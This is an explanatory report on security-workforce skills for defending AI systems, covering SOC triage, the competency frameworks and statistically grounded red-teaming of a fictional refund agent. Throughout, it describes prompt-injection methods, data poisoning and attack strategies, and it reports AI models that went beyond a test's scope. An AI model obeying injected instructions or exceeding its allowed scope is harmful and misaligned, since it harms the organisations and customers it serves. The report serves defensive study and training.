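# Workforce skills for defending AI systems: testing AI and keeping people in control of security decisions

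## Who defends AI systems, and what their work consists of

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from attack and misuse. In medium-sized and large organisations, the daily work is usually done by a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. AI has changed the work of these teams because their organisations now run AI systems that also need protection, and because the teams have begun using AI to work through alerts.

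Much of the recent change comes from large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and produce text, code or instructions for other software. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations about LLMs. At one of those SOCs, an LLM now writes the prose in incident reports, a task analysts tend to find tedious.

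### The people in a security operations centre

Some organisations run their own SOC and others buy the service. In *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David S explains that a SOC is often separate from the operational staff, so the people who manage a service are not the ones who check its logs. Analysts in an outside SOC may not know how a given service is built, and may react more slowly. He also argues that a simple service built entirely from a cloud provider's components may not need a full SOC. The operations staff then have to recognise an attack themselves and know whom to tell.

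Most people in a SOC are security analysts, and many SOCs arrange them in tiers. Tier 1 triages alerts, which means making the first decision on whether to close each alert or escalate it (pass it to someone more senior) for deeper investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which tier 2 investigates incidents and tier 3 does forensics and threat hunting, which means looking for intruders who haven't triggered an alert. Thurner and colleagues put threat hunting in tier 2, so the tier numbers are only a rough guide to seniority.

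Security engineers build and maintain the monitoring tools and write the rules that decide what raises an alert. Red teamers attack their own organisation as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses and the blind spots in those rules. Incident responders contain attacks that are under way, usually by following a playbook, a written procedure for a given kind of incident. In many teams, analysts do this as part of their job. A SOC manager or chief information security officer (CISO) keeps all this work in line with the law and with the risks the organisation is willing to run. This person also has to explain mistakes to customers, and one CISO in the interviews asked whether the analyst, the manager, the CISO or the vendor would be responsible for a mistake by an LLM.

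### The path of one alert

Servers, laptops and network equipment keep logs of what happens on them. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects these logs, relates their entries to one another and checks them against the engineers' rules. When a rule matches, for example because one address has failed to log in fifty times within a minute, the SIEM raises an alert.

A tier-1 analyst then looks at the activity around it, checking whether the address belongs to a colleague and whether any of the logins succeeded. The analyst can close the alert or escalate it, and these decisions carry very different risks. A needless escalation takes up a colleague's time. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so an attack that somebody closes by mistake can continue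 undetected.

There is no standard method for measuring how much time analysts spend on an alert. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM use in security operations, assumes 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium-severity one and 60 for a high-severity one, with half of that time spent on analysis. It also assumes that Tier 1 analysts do half of the work on a medium-severity alert and a tenth of the work on a high-severity one. These assumptions are based on operational experience, and senior practitioners reviewed them for plausibility.

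A well-documented break-in from November 2021 shows what analysts do after triage. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed it in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, working with the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The attacker first tried several machines without success. At 03:42 on 10 November the attacker reached a server with a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it, at least one of them malicious. The attacker then used the server to scan 250 outside machines and make 1,069 login attempts over the web. Nearly all of the alerts came from this later activity rather than the break-in. The analysts blocked traffic to and from the server, opened a ticket, confirmed the malicious download, and then suspended related servers. The timeline runs for six weeks, to 23 December, and ends with the team restoring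 an image of the server for forensic study and shutting the server down. The SOC detected 66% of its true attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

That SOC has nine members. Between 2018 and 2022, its network monitoring produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which related to a true attack. At the ten minutes per minor alert assumed in the economic model, reviewing 24,000 alerts would take 4,000 hours. Nobody can staff that, so software has to dispose of most alerts before a person sees them. Since 2020, a router at the centre has also automatically blocked some of the offending addresses. The data come from one research facility with an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from them. But it is common for a SOC to have more alerts than its analysts can review, and this explains much of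 the interest in AI.

Triage can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that a person or tool judges to be an attack. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about an LLM that kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack that a person or tool judges harmless. Before the data breach at the American retailer Target, for example, the security tools raised alerts, but the SOC did not heed them.

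Analysts use "false positive" more loosely than this. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found from a survey and interviews that most alerts that practitioners call false positives are benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity has a legitimate explanation in that organisation. In the Illinois data, 49% of alerts were of this kind, and at least another 27% came from real attacks that failed. An analyst has to know the organisation to sort out such cases, because general knowledge of attacks is not enough. Some attacks never reach triage. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 true attacks in the period.

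### Security of AI, and AI for security

The phrase "AI and cybersecurity" covers two kinds of work. Security of AI means protecting AI systems, their data and their tools from attack and misuse. AI for security means using AI to do or support security work. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first "Secure" and the second "Defend", and adds "Thwart" for resisting attackers who use AI. An insurer that sets premiums with a model needs security of AI even if its security operations center (SOC) has never used an AI tool. A SOC that adopts an AI tool needs both kinds of work, because the tool is itself an AI system that must be protected.

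Alert triage shows how the two overlap. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can search, run commands or change systems over several steps. A triage agent receives an alert, queries the SIEM for related activity, and decides whether to close or escalate the alert. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a small prototype that also looks up how important the affected machine is and what other defenders know about the threat. The prototype escalated an attack on a critical web server and closed an alert about an odd browser name that turned out to come from an automated build system. The test used six invented alerts, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence of how well such agents work.

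This helps the SOC with its busiest task, but an attacker will notice that the agent reads text written by strangers. A website visitor can choose the name their browser reports, and the server copies that name into its log. The visitor could replace the name with a sentence saying that the request is an authorised test and that the alert should be closed. If the agent obeys, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an NCSC post by David C from December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it for interview.

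Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from or, in a wider use of the term, the data it later consults. One of the CISOs interviewed imagined an LLM that judges new alerts by comparing them with old ones. An attacker who got a few intrusions recorded as routine maintenance could more easily get the next one past the LLM.

The damage depends on what the agent can do. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker gets direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can lock accounts or cut servers off from the network, the attacker could do a lot of damage. The prototype with the six alerts had read-only permission, which removes most of this danger, but in a SOC a closed alert may be all the attacker wants.

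Practitioners seem well aware of prompt injection and data poisoning. Thurner and colleagues had left both off the list of risks they put to participants, but participants kept raising them. One red teamer had found a misconfigured AI assistant that gave access to all employees' salaries, and another wanted playbooks for attacks on LLMs. The sample was small, mostly Western European and probably keener on LLMs than average, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks occur. The responses do suggest a gap in knowledge, since a security engineer who uses LLMs every day admitted to not being sure what they do in the background. An analyst who works with a triage agent is often the first person who could notice that somebody has manipulated it, but is unlikely to notice without knowing how the manipulation works.

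### What makes an AI system different to defend

Much of the work of defending AI systems is the same as defending other software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teams and ordinary cyber red teams should merge. It observes that most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and that attackers target whichever part is weakest. A stolen password gives an attacker access to an AI system just as it does to any other system. But the models have some properties that defenders' usual habits don't suit.

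The same input to an LLM can give different outputs. The model computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, and the software around it usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance. A single test therefore proves little. Suppose an injection works in one attempt out of twenty, and attempts are independent. A tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time, and one who tries it ten times will still miss it in about 60% of cases (0.95 to the tenth power is roughly 0.6). An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a more than 99% chance of getting through at least once. Security staff who are used to a flaw being either present or absent have to learn to think in terms of how often an attack succeeds. One red teamer told Thurner and colleagues that "you cannot roll the dice when generating alarms", and for some this is reason enough to keep LLMs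 out of detection altogether.

When an AI system fails, the cause is hard to trace. A model's behaviour comes from a very large set of learned numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of it. Programmers write source code so that other people can read it, and an investigator can often trace a fault to a particular line, though Sinha and colleagues note that defenders also deal with closed or badly documented programs that they know only from the outside. Megas and colleagues describe weaknesses in AI systems as harder to identify, verify, diagnose and document than those of other computer systems. An incident responder may establish that an agent closed the wrong alert, and on what evidence, without finding out why it did so or whether it will do it again.

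The lack of a patch for many weaknesses changes the work most. David C explains this by comparing them with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Programmers solved that problem at the root with parameterised queries, which send the database its commands and the visitor's text separately, so the text is never executed as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives its instructions and the CV it is reading as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from that sequence. Training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions lowers the risk, as does marking outside text as data, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove it. Blocking known phrases helps little, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

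This difference is also partly one of degree. Sinha and colleagues point to two long-standing problems in ordinary computing, the Spectre flaws in modern processors and the weaknesses of the protocol networks use to exchange routing information. The industry patches particular exploits where it can, makes attacks harder, and adds defences around the weak part. With LLMs, weaknesses that can't be fully fixed are the norm rather than the exception. David C therefore wants the main safeguards to sit outside the model, in conventional software that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He also passes on the rule of thumb that an LLM should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. A triage agent fits this rule badly because its job requires it to search the SIEM while reading text that strangers have left in the logs.

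An organisation that hires and trains people for this work therefore faces three questions. What must its defenders be able to test, given that a system's failures are intermittent and some of its weaknesses are permanent? Which security tasks can they leave to AI, given the harm that a single wrongly closed alert can do? And how do people keep the power to decide, whether they approve each action before it happens (a human in the loop) or watch a system that acts by itself and step in when necessary (a human on the loop)?

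## What defenders need to know, according to the competency frameworks

One company's "SOC analyst" may do the same job as another's "cyber defence specialist", and a college can't tell from either title what to teach. A competency framework is meant to fix this with a common list of short, numbered statements about what people in a field do and what they need to know to do it. Employers can copy the statements into job descriptions, and teachers can build courses around them.

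The main US competency framework is the Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, usually called the NICE Framework after the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, the NIST programme that maintains it. NIST first published it in 2017 and revises parts of it about once or twice a year.

### The parts of the NICE Framework

The framework consists of task, knowledge and skill statements. Tasks describe the work, while knowledge and skill statements describe what someone must know or be able to do to complete it, according to a NIST poster (2025). For the task "Determine causes of network alerts", an analyst would need "Knowledge of network attack characteristics" and "Skill in performing log file analysis". According to NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025), a summary of the changes made that December, the catalogue then had 946 tasks, 662 knowledge statements and 540 skill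 statements.

A work role combines all three kinds. The examples above come from the Incident Response role. The University of the Philippines' *NICE Framework v2.2.0 Protection & Defense (PD) Category*, a reference list compiled from NIST's spreadsheet, lists 29 tasks, 54 knowledge statements and 23 skill statements for that role. Roles share many statements. Of the 106 for Incident Response, 61 also appear in Defensive Cybersecurity, the role for people who analyse data from security tools.

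A competency area contains only knowledge and skill statements on one subject, such as cloud security or cryptography. In *Incorporating AI Tasks, Knowledge, and Skills in the NICE Framework*, Prebil (2024) calls roles "work-focused" and areas "learner-focused". Someone in any role can add an area, so a forensic examiner who needs to learn about AI can add the AI Security area without changing jobs.

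### The AI Security area

When NIST introduced its competency areas in March 2024, AI Security (NF-COM-002) had a title and a one-sentence description but no statements. NIST released a draft list of statements in June 2025 and took comments until 17 July (NIST, *Proposed NICE Framework Updates for Public Comment*, 2025). The final list, released on 3 December 2025, has 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements.

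NIST wrote 31 of the knowledge statements and 7 of the skill statements for this release. The other 52 were already in the framework, so more than half of what NIST expects people to learn about AI security was written for other security work. This fits Sinha and colleagues' point that most AI systems consist largely of ordinary software.

The description changed in the same release. The 2024 wording, which still appears on the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security*, describes someone who can secure AI against cyberattacks, make sure it is "adequately contained where it is used", and reduce the threat from AI that is malicious or has malicious users. The new wording describes someone who can understand AI systems and use them securely, in a way that "maximizes AI's benefits while minimizing potential negative risks".

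The first description is of a defender. The second describes a careful user who could work in any department, and it no longer mentions attackers or containment, although David C's main advice about LLMs was to limit what the system can do from outside the model. Under Prebil's plan of September 2024, the area would cover the security of AI systems, and separate new statements would cover the use of AI in security tasks such as malware analysis and report writing. The new description instead centres on secure use.

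The one-sentence description doesn't determine what the 90 statements contain. Some of NIST's sources for them deal directly with attacks on AI, including the Defense Department's workforce framework and the CyberAI project, which designs university programmes. But a recruiter is more likely to read the description than the statements. In 2024, an employer who advertised for competence in AI Security was asking for someone to defend AI systems. Today, a person who has learned to use a chatbot without leaking company data could reasonably claim to fit part of the description.

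In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who runs the framework's development, says that the AI Security area will hold a "broad, basic" set of statements, and that more specific content on securing AI and using it for security will go into the work roles. This division is sensible, but it depends on NIST adding that content to the roles. Version 2.2.0, from April 2026, added a role for managing supply-chain risk and updated the areas on cryptography and DevSecOps (building security into software development and operations). NIST's *Change Logs* list no change to AI Security in that version. None of its 106 statements for Incident Response or 181 statements for Digital Forensics mentions AI. Yet if a triage agent closes an alert about a real attack, people in these two roles will probably have to find out why.

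### What the statements can test

The AI Security competency area has 3.5 knowledge statements for every skill statement. This isn't unusual for the framework. The Vulnerability Analysis role has the same ratio, with 63 knowledge and 18 skill statements. But that role also has 15 tasks, which give an examiner some idea of what to ask a candidate to do, while competency areas have no tasks.

Knowledge is easy to test with a multiple-choice exam, but testing a skill requires someone to watch the candidate work or examine the result. If an exam gave each of the 90 statements equal weight, a candidate could score 78% without ever using an AI system.

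A candidate can define prompt injection correctly, explain why it has no complete fix, and still not know how to test whether it works against the triage agent in their own SOC. A practical exam might give the candidate a working agent and a set of logs, and ask them to make the agent close an alert that it should escalate, estimate how often the attack works, and explain what an attacker could do with it. The examiner would also have to set the pass mark. "Skill in performing log file analysis" is a reasonable requirement for an analyst, but it doesn't specify how large the log is or how many intrusions the analyst may miss.

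### The Defense Department's AI roles

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has its own framework, developed partly from the original NICE Framework. DoW CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework* lists 74 work roles in seven groups, called workforce elements. The data and AI element has 11 roles, five of them with AI in the title. The department therefore has specialist AI jobs, whereas NIST treats AI as a subject that anyone can add to their existing job.

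The role closest to this report's subject is AI test and evaluation. DoD's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist* lists 67 core statements: 24 tasks, 30 knowledge statements, 11 skills and 2 abilities. Eight of the knowledge statements, on matters such as networking and risk management, apply to every role in the framework. The tasks fall roughly into the following groups:

- **Planning (7 tasks):** writing test plans, choosing methods and metrics, and working out the risks and limits of the planned tests.
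- **Testing (11 tasks):** measuring how well the system works, how secure and reliable it is, and how people use it. One task is to "Test AI tools against adversarial attacks in operationally realistic environments".
- **Judging and reporting (5 tasks):** recording the data, deciding how much confidence the results justify, and telling the right people about deficiencies.
- **Keeping up to date (1 task):** following changes in the department's principles for AI.

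Much of the list suits the way AI systems fail. One task is to "Conduct hypothesis testing using statistical processes", which a tester needs when an attack works only some of the time. The list also includes skill in deciding how rigorously to test a given system. Another skill is finding rare but serious risks in training data, which would help against data poisoning.

The list gives little detail about security testing, though. Only one of the 24 tasks mentions attacks, and most of the others would apply equally to a system that nobody was attacking. None of the 67 statements mentions language models, prompts or agents. General wording stays current for longer, but an employer who wants someone to test an LLM agent has to work out most of the details alone.

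The department also separates AI testing from red-teaming. Isnor (2026), in *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, a presentation by an official who works on the department's cyber workforce, lists a new role called Red Team Specialist. The role belongs to the cyberspace effects element, and a different office is responsible for it. Sinha and colleagues would merge the two kinds of team, but the department gives them separate roles, with qualification deadlines a year apart.

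The department distinguishes knowledge from skill more explicitly than NIST's AI Security area does. Its staff qualify in two stages. In the foundational stage, they demonstrate knowledge through a degree, a training course or a commercial certificate. In the residential stage, they demonstrate capability on the job. Staff in data and AI roles have until 15 February 2028 to meet the foundational requirement. Isnor expects the department's annual reports to cover their residential qualifications only from the round that ends in January 2029, and that date is tentative. Until then, the annual figures won't show how many of the department's AI testers have demonstrated on the job that they can test AI.

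### The European framework

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) presented its *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. It has 12 role profiles and is much shorter than the American frameworks. ISC2 (2025), a membership body that issues security certificates, reports that 16 EU member states use the ECSF as a national standard, a guide to training or a way of classifying jobs.

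ENISA has reviewed the framework in light of AI and concluded that it needs no fundamental change. Fabio Di Franco, who works on skills at ENISA, told an ISC2 event that AI brings new requirements in law, security, risk, tools and threats, but that organisations can add these to the existing profiles. An organisation may also want a coordinator for AI governance, which ENISA regards as a business job rather than a security one.

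This is probably the most realistic approach for a small team, since one the size of the Illinois SOC is unlikely to hire a separate AI tester. But when AI is a small part of twelve jobs, everyone can assume that somebody else is testing the triage agent. A manager who follows the European model should therefore assign that duty to a particular person.

ENISA is also revising the framework to align it with new EU rules and the life cycle of secure digital products, address emerging threats, and add proficiency levels. The levels could help with the missing pass mark, since an employer could ask for a beginner's or an expert's command of a skill. ENISA's *European Cybersecurity Skills Conference 2026* lists AI among the technologies the revision needs to take into account, so the profiles may change more than the earlier review suggested. ENISA plans a public consultation for the end of 2026.

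### What each role needs

None of these frameworks has a list for the four kinds of people who do most of this work in an ordinary organisation, so the table below puts one together. It uses the sources above and two more of the Defense Department's AI roles. The *AI/ML Specialist* designs and builds AI systems, and the *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* assesses technical and social risks from the purchase or design of a system through to its use. The choice of role for each row is a judgement. The items in the last column are inferences from the weaknesses of AI systems described earlier and don't come from the frameworks.

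| Role | Competencies from the frameworks | Further needs (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | NICE Incident Response role, from the University of the Philippines list: triage incidents, find the cause of an alert, analyse log files, know how network attacks look | Recognise which text in an alert a stranger could have written; check some of the alerts an agent has closed against the original logs; know which odd-looking activity is normal in the organisation |
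| Red teamer | AI test and evaluation role, DoD: test AI against attacks in realistic conditions, use statistics, decide how rigorous a test should be, report deficiencies | Repeat an attack often enough to estimate how often it succeeds; plant instructions in data that an agent reads; attack the ordinary software around the model too |
| Security engineer | AI/ML role, DoD: algorithms, programming, mathematics. AI test and evaluation role, DoD: how AI connects to cloud services and other infrastructure | Limit an agent's permissions with software outside the model; keep a record of what the agent read and did; build defences around weaknesses that have no patch |
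| Manager or CISO | AI risk and ethics role, DoD: assign responsibility for risks, know the law on AI and data, repeat the risk assessment after a major change | Decide which actions an agent may take without approval; settle who answers for a wrongly closed alert before it happens; give analysts time to check the AI's work |

The table lists at least one AI role that the red teamer, the engineer and the manager can each borrow from. It lists none for the analyst, although analysts are the most likely to work with a triage agent all day. Under the NICE Framework, an analyst would have to add the AI Security area.

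A 2026 ISC2 survey suggests that judging an AI tool's work is becoming a regular part of a defender's job. ISC2 presented the results in July in NIST's webinar *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026). Over the previous year, 65% of respondents had spent more time deciding when to trust or act on an AI recommendation, and 63% had spent more time reviewing or validating AI output. By contrast, 32% had spent more time on hands-on security tasks and 35% had spent less. These figures are respondents' own estimates of their time. An employer who hires an analyst on the basis of the Incident Response statements alone would not be testing the ability to judge an AI tool's work.

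### The size of the gap

The best-known figures on missing skills come from ISC2's 2025 workforce study, which the same webinar summarised. Of the security professionals surveyed, 41% named AI as a skill their teams needed, more than any other subject. Cloud security came second with 36%, followed by risk assessment with 29%. Penetration testing, the ordinary kind of attack testing, got 24%.

The overall need for skills also seems to have grown. In 2025, 59% of respondents said their organisation had critical (23%) or significant (36%) skills needs, up from 44% in 2024. The share reporting any skills need rose from 90% to 95%, but this figure is less informative because almost everyone reports some need.

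These numbers measure which skills people think their teams lack, because ISC2 didn't test anyone. The rise of 15 percentage points could come partly from greater awareness, since a respondent who has just read about AI attacks may report a gap that they hadn't noticed a year earlier. It could also reflect the staff and budget cuts that ISC2 describes in the same study. A team that loses its only cloud specialist, for example, has a new skills need. ISC2 also has an interest in the result, because it sells certificates to people who want to close such gaps. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want confirmation from an organization that doesn't sell certificates.

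The bigger problem, for defending AI systems, is that the survey's answer category "artificial intelligence" could mean testing a chatbot for prompt injection, choosing a triage tool or writing reports with an LLM. In the same study, 28% of respondents said their team had integrated AI security tools into its work, another 19% were testing such tools and 22% were just starting to evaluate them. Many of the 41% may therefore have been thinking of people who can use AI for security. The study supports the claim that security teams feel short of AI skills, but it didn't measure how many of them lack someone who can test an AI system for weaknesses.

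## How an AI system is tested for security, step by step

A fictional online shop has handed its customer service to an AI agent. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up orders, writes replies, and can refund up to €200 on an order without human approval. The shop wants to know whether a stranger could get money out of the agent by sending the right message. To find out, it needs AI red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by acting as an adversary would. The shop's figures below are also fictional.

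### Agreeing on the rules

Before the test starts, the shop and its testers agree on written rules of engagement, which state what the test may touch, who may stop it and whom to inform. Sinha and colleagues divide the duties between the two sides. The host organisation sets the scope, names the attackers it worries about, and gives the testers legal protection as long as they act in good faith. The testers contribute lessons from earlier tests, stay within the agreed bounds, and disclose what they find under the agreed procedure. The two sides also settle in advance which of them will warn other companies about a flaw and when the testers may publish it.

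The shop decides to have a copy of the agent tested. The copy has made-up customers, a mailbox that nobody else uses, and a payment system that records refunds without sending money. The agreement names a manager who can halt the test at any hour. Whoever drafts the agreement has to understand contracts and know the system well enough to see where a test could affect live business.

People often forget about companies that haven't signed the permission, such as the AI provider that rents the shop its model. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading providers often don't protect good-faith security research, so the shop's permission may not stop the provider from closing the testers' account. If the testers use AI agents, a written scope isn't enough to keep the agents within bounds. OpenAI reported in 2026 that models had gone beyond the scope of a test by the UK's AI Security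 Institute, although the prompt named several systems as out of scope.

### Attackers, and what they can reach

The testers then write a threat model, which states who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Sinha and colleagues criticise AI red teams for often not stating one. As a result, some researchers work hard to make a chatbot reveal forbidden information that an attacker could find with a web search.

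The shop's most likely attacker is a patient person with an email address who wants refunds for goods they plan to keep. Another might want a customer's home address. Neither can see the agent's instructions or change the shop's code. It helps to include someone from the returns department in the discussion, because they know how people already cheat the shop without AI.

The threat model also affects how to read the result. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. Participants could read the whole conversation that led up to their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find this out first, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. That bound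 doesn't cover a customer who corresponds with the shop for weeks. The shop's testers decide to try attacks both with and without inside knowledge, so some start with only the shop's email address and others get the agent's full instructions.

Next, the testers list the model and its version, the data the agent reads, the tools it can use, and the permissions behind those tools. For each piece of data, they ask who could have written it. The shop's agent reads message texts, attachments, the names on customer accounts, notes from couriers, and photos of damaged goods, all of which outsiders supply. Even the photos can contain instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained partly on images. In one example, it produced a realistic picture of a coffee-shop receipt that included the attacker's web address.

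Testers need to know which requests the software behind each tool will accept, for example whether the refund tool would let the agent refund €200 on a €15 order. A security engineer can find out by reading the tool's code and checking the agent account's actual permissions, which may be broader than those in the design document. An inventory that lists the model but not this software will miss some of the easiest ways to attack the system.

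### Probing the agent

Attackers tend to try the easiest methods first, so the testers do too. Before testing the model, they try to log in as another customer, guess order numbers, and call the refund tool without going through the agent.

Prompt injection comes in two forms. In a direct injection, the attacker addresses the model as its user and tries to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves instructions in material the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or a courier's note. The two are hard to separate in a mail agent, because a customer's message is both a request the agent should act on and text from a stranger. Ignoring all instructions in the mail would make the agent useless. The testers also try to extract data, such as the agent's own instructions or other customers' records, and to poison the old cases the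 agent consults.

Public catalogues help testers avoid overlooking a whole class of attack. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, note that OWASP, a foundation for software security, puts prompt injection first in its top ten risks for LLM applications. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques real attackers use, and ATLAS, its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, point to NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that includes exercises imitating real break-in attempts. Such documents give testers a shared vocabulary, a checklist and perhaps an argument for a budget, but testers still have to work out which attack succeeds against the particular agent they are testing.

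Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies. The most successful, which worked in 4.3% of attempts, was to imitate the model's own reasoning so that the model would take the attacker's conclusion for its own. Telling the model to stop checking for danger worked in 4.1%, and promising rewards or threatening penalties worked in 4.0%. The best strategies usually differed between kinds of agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a simulated test environment for agents, also found that no single strategy dominated in customer-relations software, which is close to what the shop uses. The platform's automated attacker typically needed only two to five rounds of revision to succeed. A tester who only repeats one well-known phrase therefore covers very little of what an attacker could try.

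The published case most like the shop's agent is an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, chatting with customers, setting prices and ordering stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three using forged data that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

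The shop's testers need to be able to read the log of tool calls, because the agent's replies may not reveal such an attack. For example, the agent may issue an unwarranted refund while its reply mentions only delivery times. In the competition, an attack usually counted as successful only if it left no trace in the agent's final answer to the user, and 8,648 attempts met the criteria.

### What a success rate means

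The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a given attack achieves its goal. The testers have to define "attempt" and "goal" before they start counting. Mulla and colleagues analysed data from Crucible, an online platform where people try to solve puzzles by breaking AI systems. In the same data, only 1.97% of individual messages succeeded, yet people eventually solved 48.79% of the puzzles they took on. A reported success rate is therefore ambiguous unless its denominator is given.

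The choice of goal can change the result just as much. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its official rate was 8.5%, because only roughly half of these also met the criteria for the visible reply, such as concealment. The shop loses money whether or not the agent mentions the refund, so its testers use the payment records to count every wrong refund.

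Suppose the first 100 attempts all fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 failures, the upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3%.

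If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes k independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table combines the two formulas for 100 attempts.

| Attempts in the test, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Attacker's chance of at least one success at that rate |
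|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

After 100 failed attempts, the testers can't rule out that an attacker who also makes 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To rule out a chance above 5%, the testers would need about 6,000 attempts with no successes.

The shop's agent does worse than that, issuing 4 wrong refunds in 400 attempts, a rate of 1% (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 2.5%). An attacker who sends 100 messages therefore has between about a 24% and a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong refund. The tester has to know enough statistics to put that range in the report, because a manager who reads only that the agent resisted 99% of attacks, which is also true, will probably underestimate the risk.

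All this assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects the next. For a large crowd of attackers this can be roughly right, since successes in the competition grew about in line with attempts for every model. For a single test it often fails:

- Attempts resemble one another. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are closer to one attempt than to three hundred. In the competition, 63 successful attacks were near copies of a single template. They all came from one participant, and the template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Testers who never thought of it could have recorded thousands of failures and still missed it.
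- Attackers learn. In an experiment by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker that saw the result of each attempt and revised the next one did better than an attacker that spent the same number of attempts independently.
- A successful attack can be used again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone who has found a working message no longer faces odds of 1%.
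- An average can hide the weak spot. On Crucible, 28.14% of submissions succeeded for the easiest puzzle and 0.03% for the hardest. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, 0.5%, but all of its failures fell in 13 of 37 scenarios. The shop should therefore report refunds and leaked addresses separately.

### Why fixed test sets overstate safety

Many organisations test with a published collection of attacks. This is cheap, repeatable and useful for comparing two versions of the same agent, but it is poor evidence of safety. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

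Developers can see published attacks and often train their defences on them, so a low attack success rate may show only that a defence recognises those attacks. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has learned its training examples too closely is still useful for similar cases, but an attacker looks for cases that differ from them.

A collection of attacks developed against weak models can also make a strong model look invulnerable. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models in the competition, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models.

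OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how much the score depends on the attacks. The model resisted every recorded human attack from the competition, apart from one that the automatic grader had wrongly counted as a success. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. On OpenAI's harder sets, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and kinds of task that weren't in the model's robustness training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had no obvious reason to understate the results on the harder sets.

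The shop's testers can reasonably spend the first morning trying a public collection of attacks. After that, they have to write attacks for this agent and its defences. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every defence in the system, because a real attacker may eventually work it out.

### People and automated attackers

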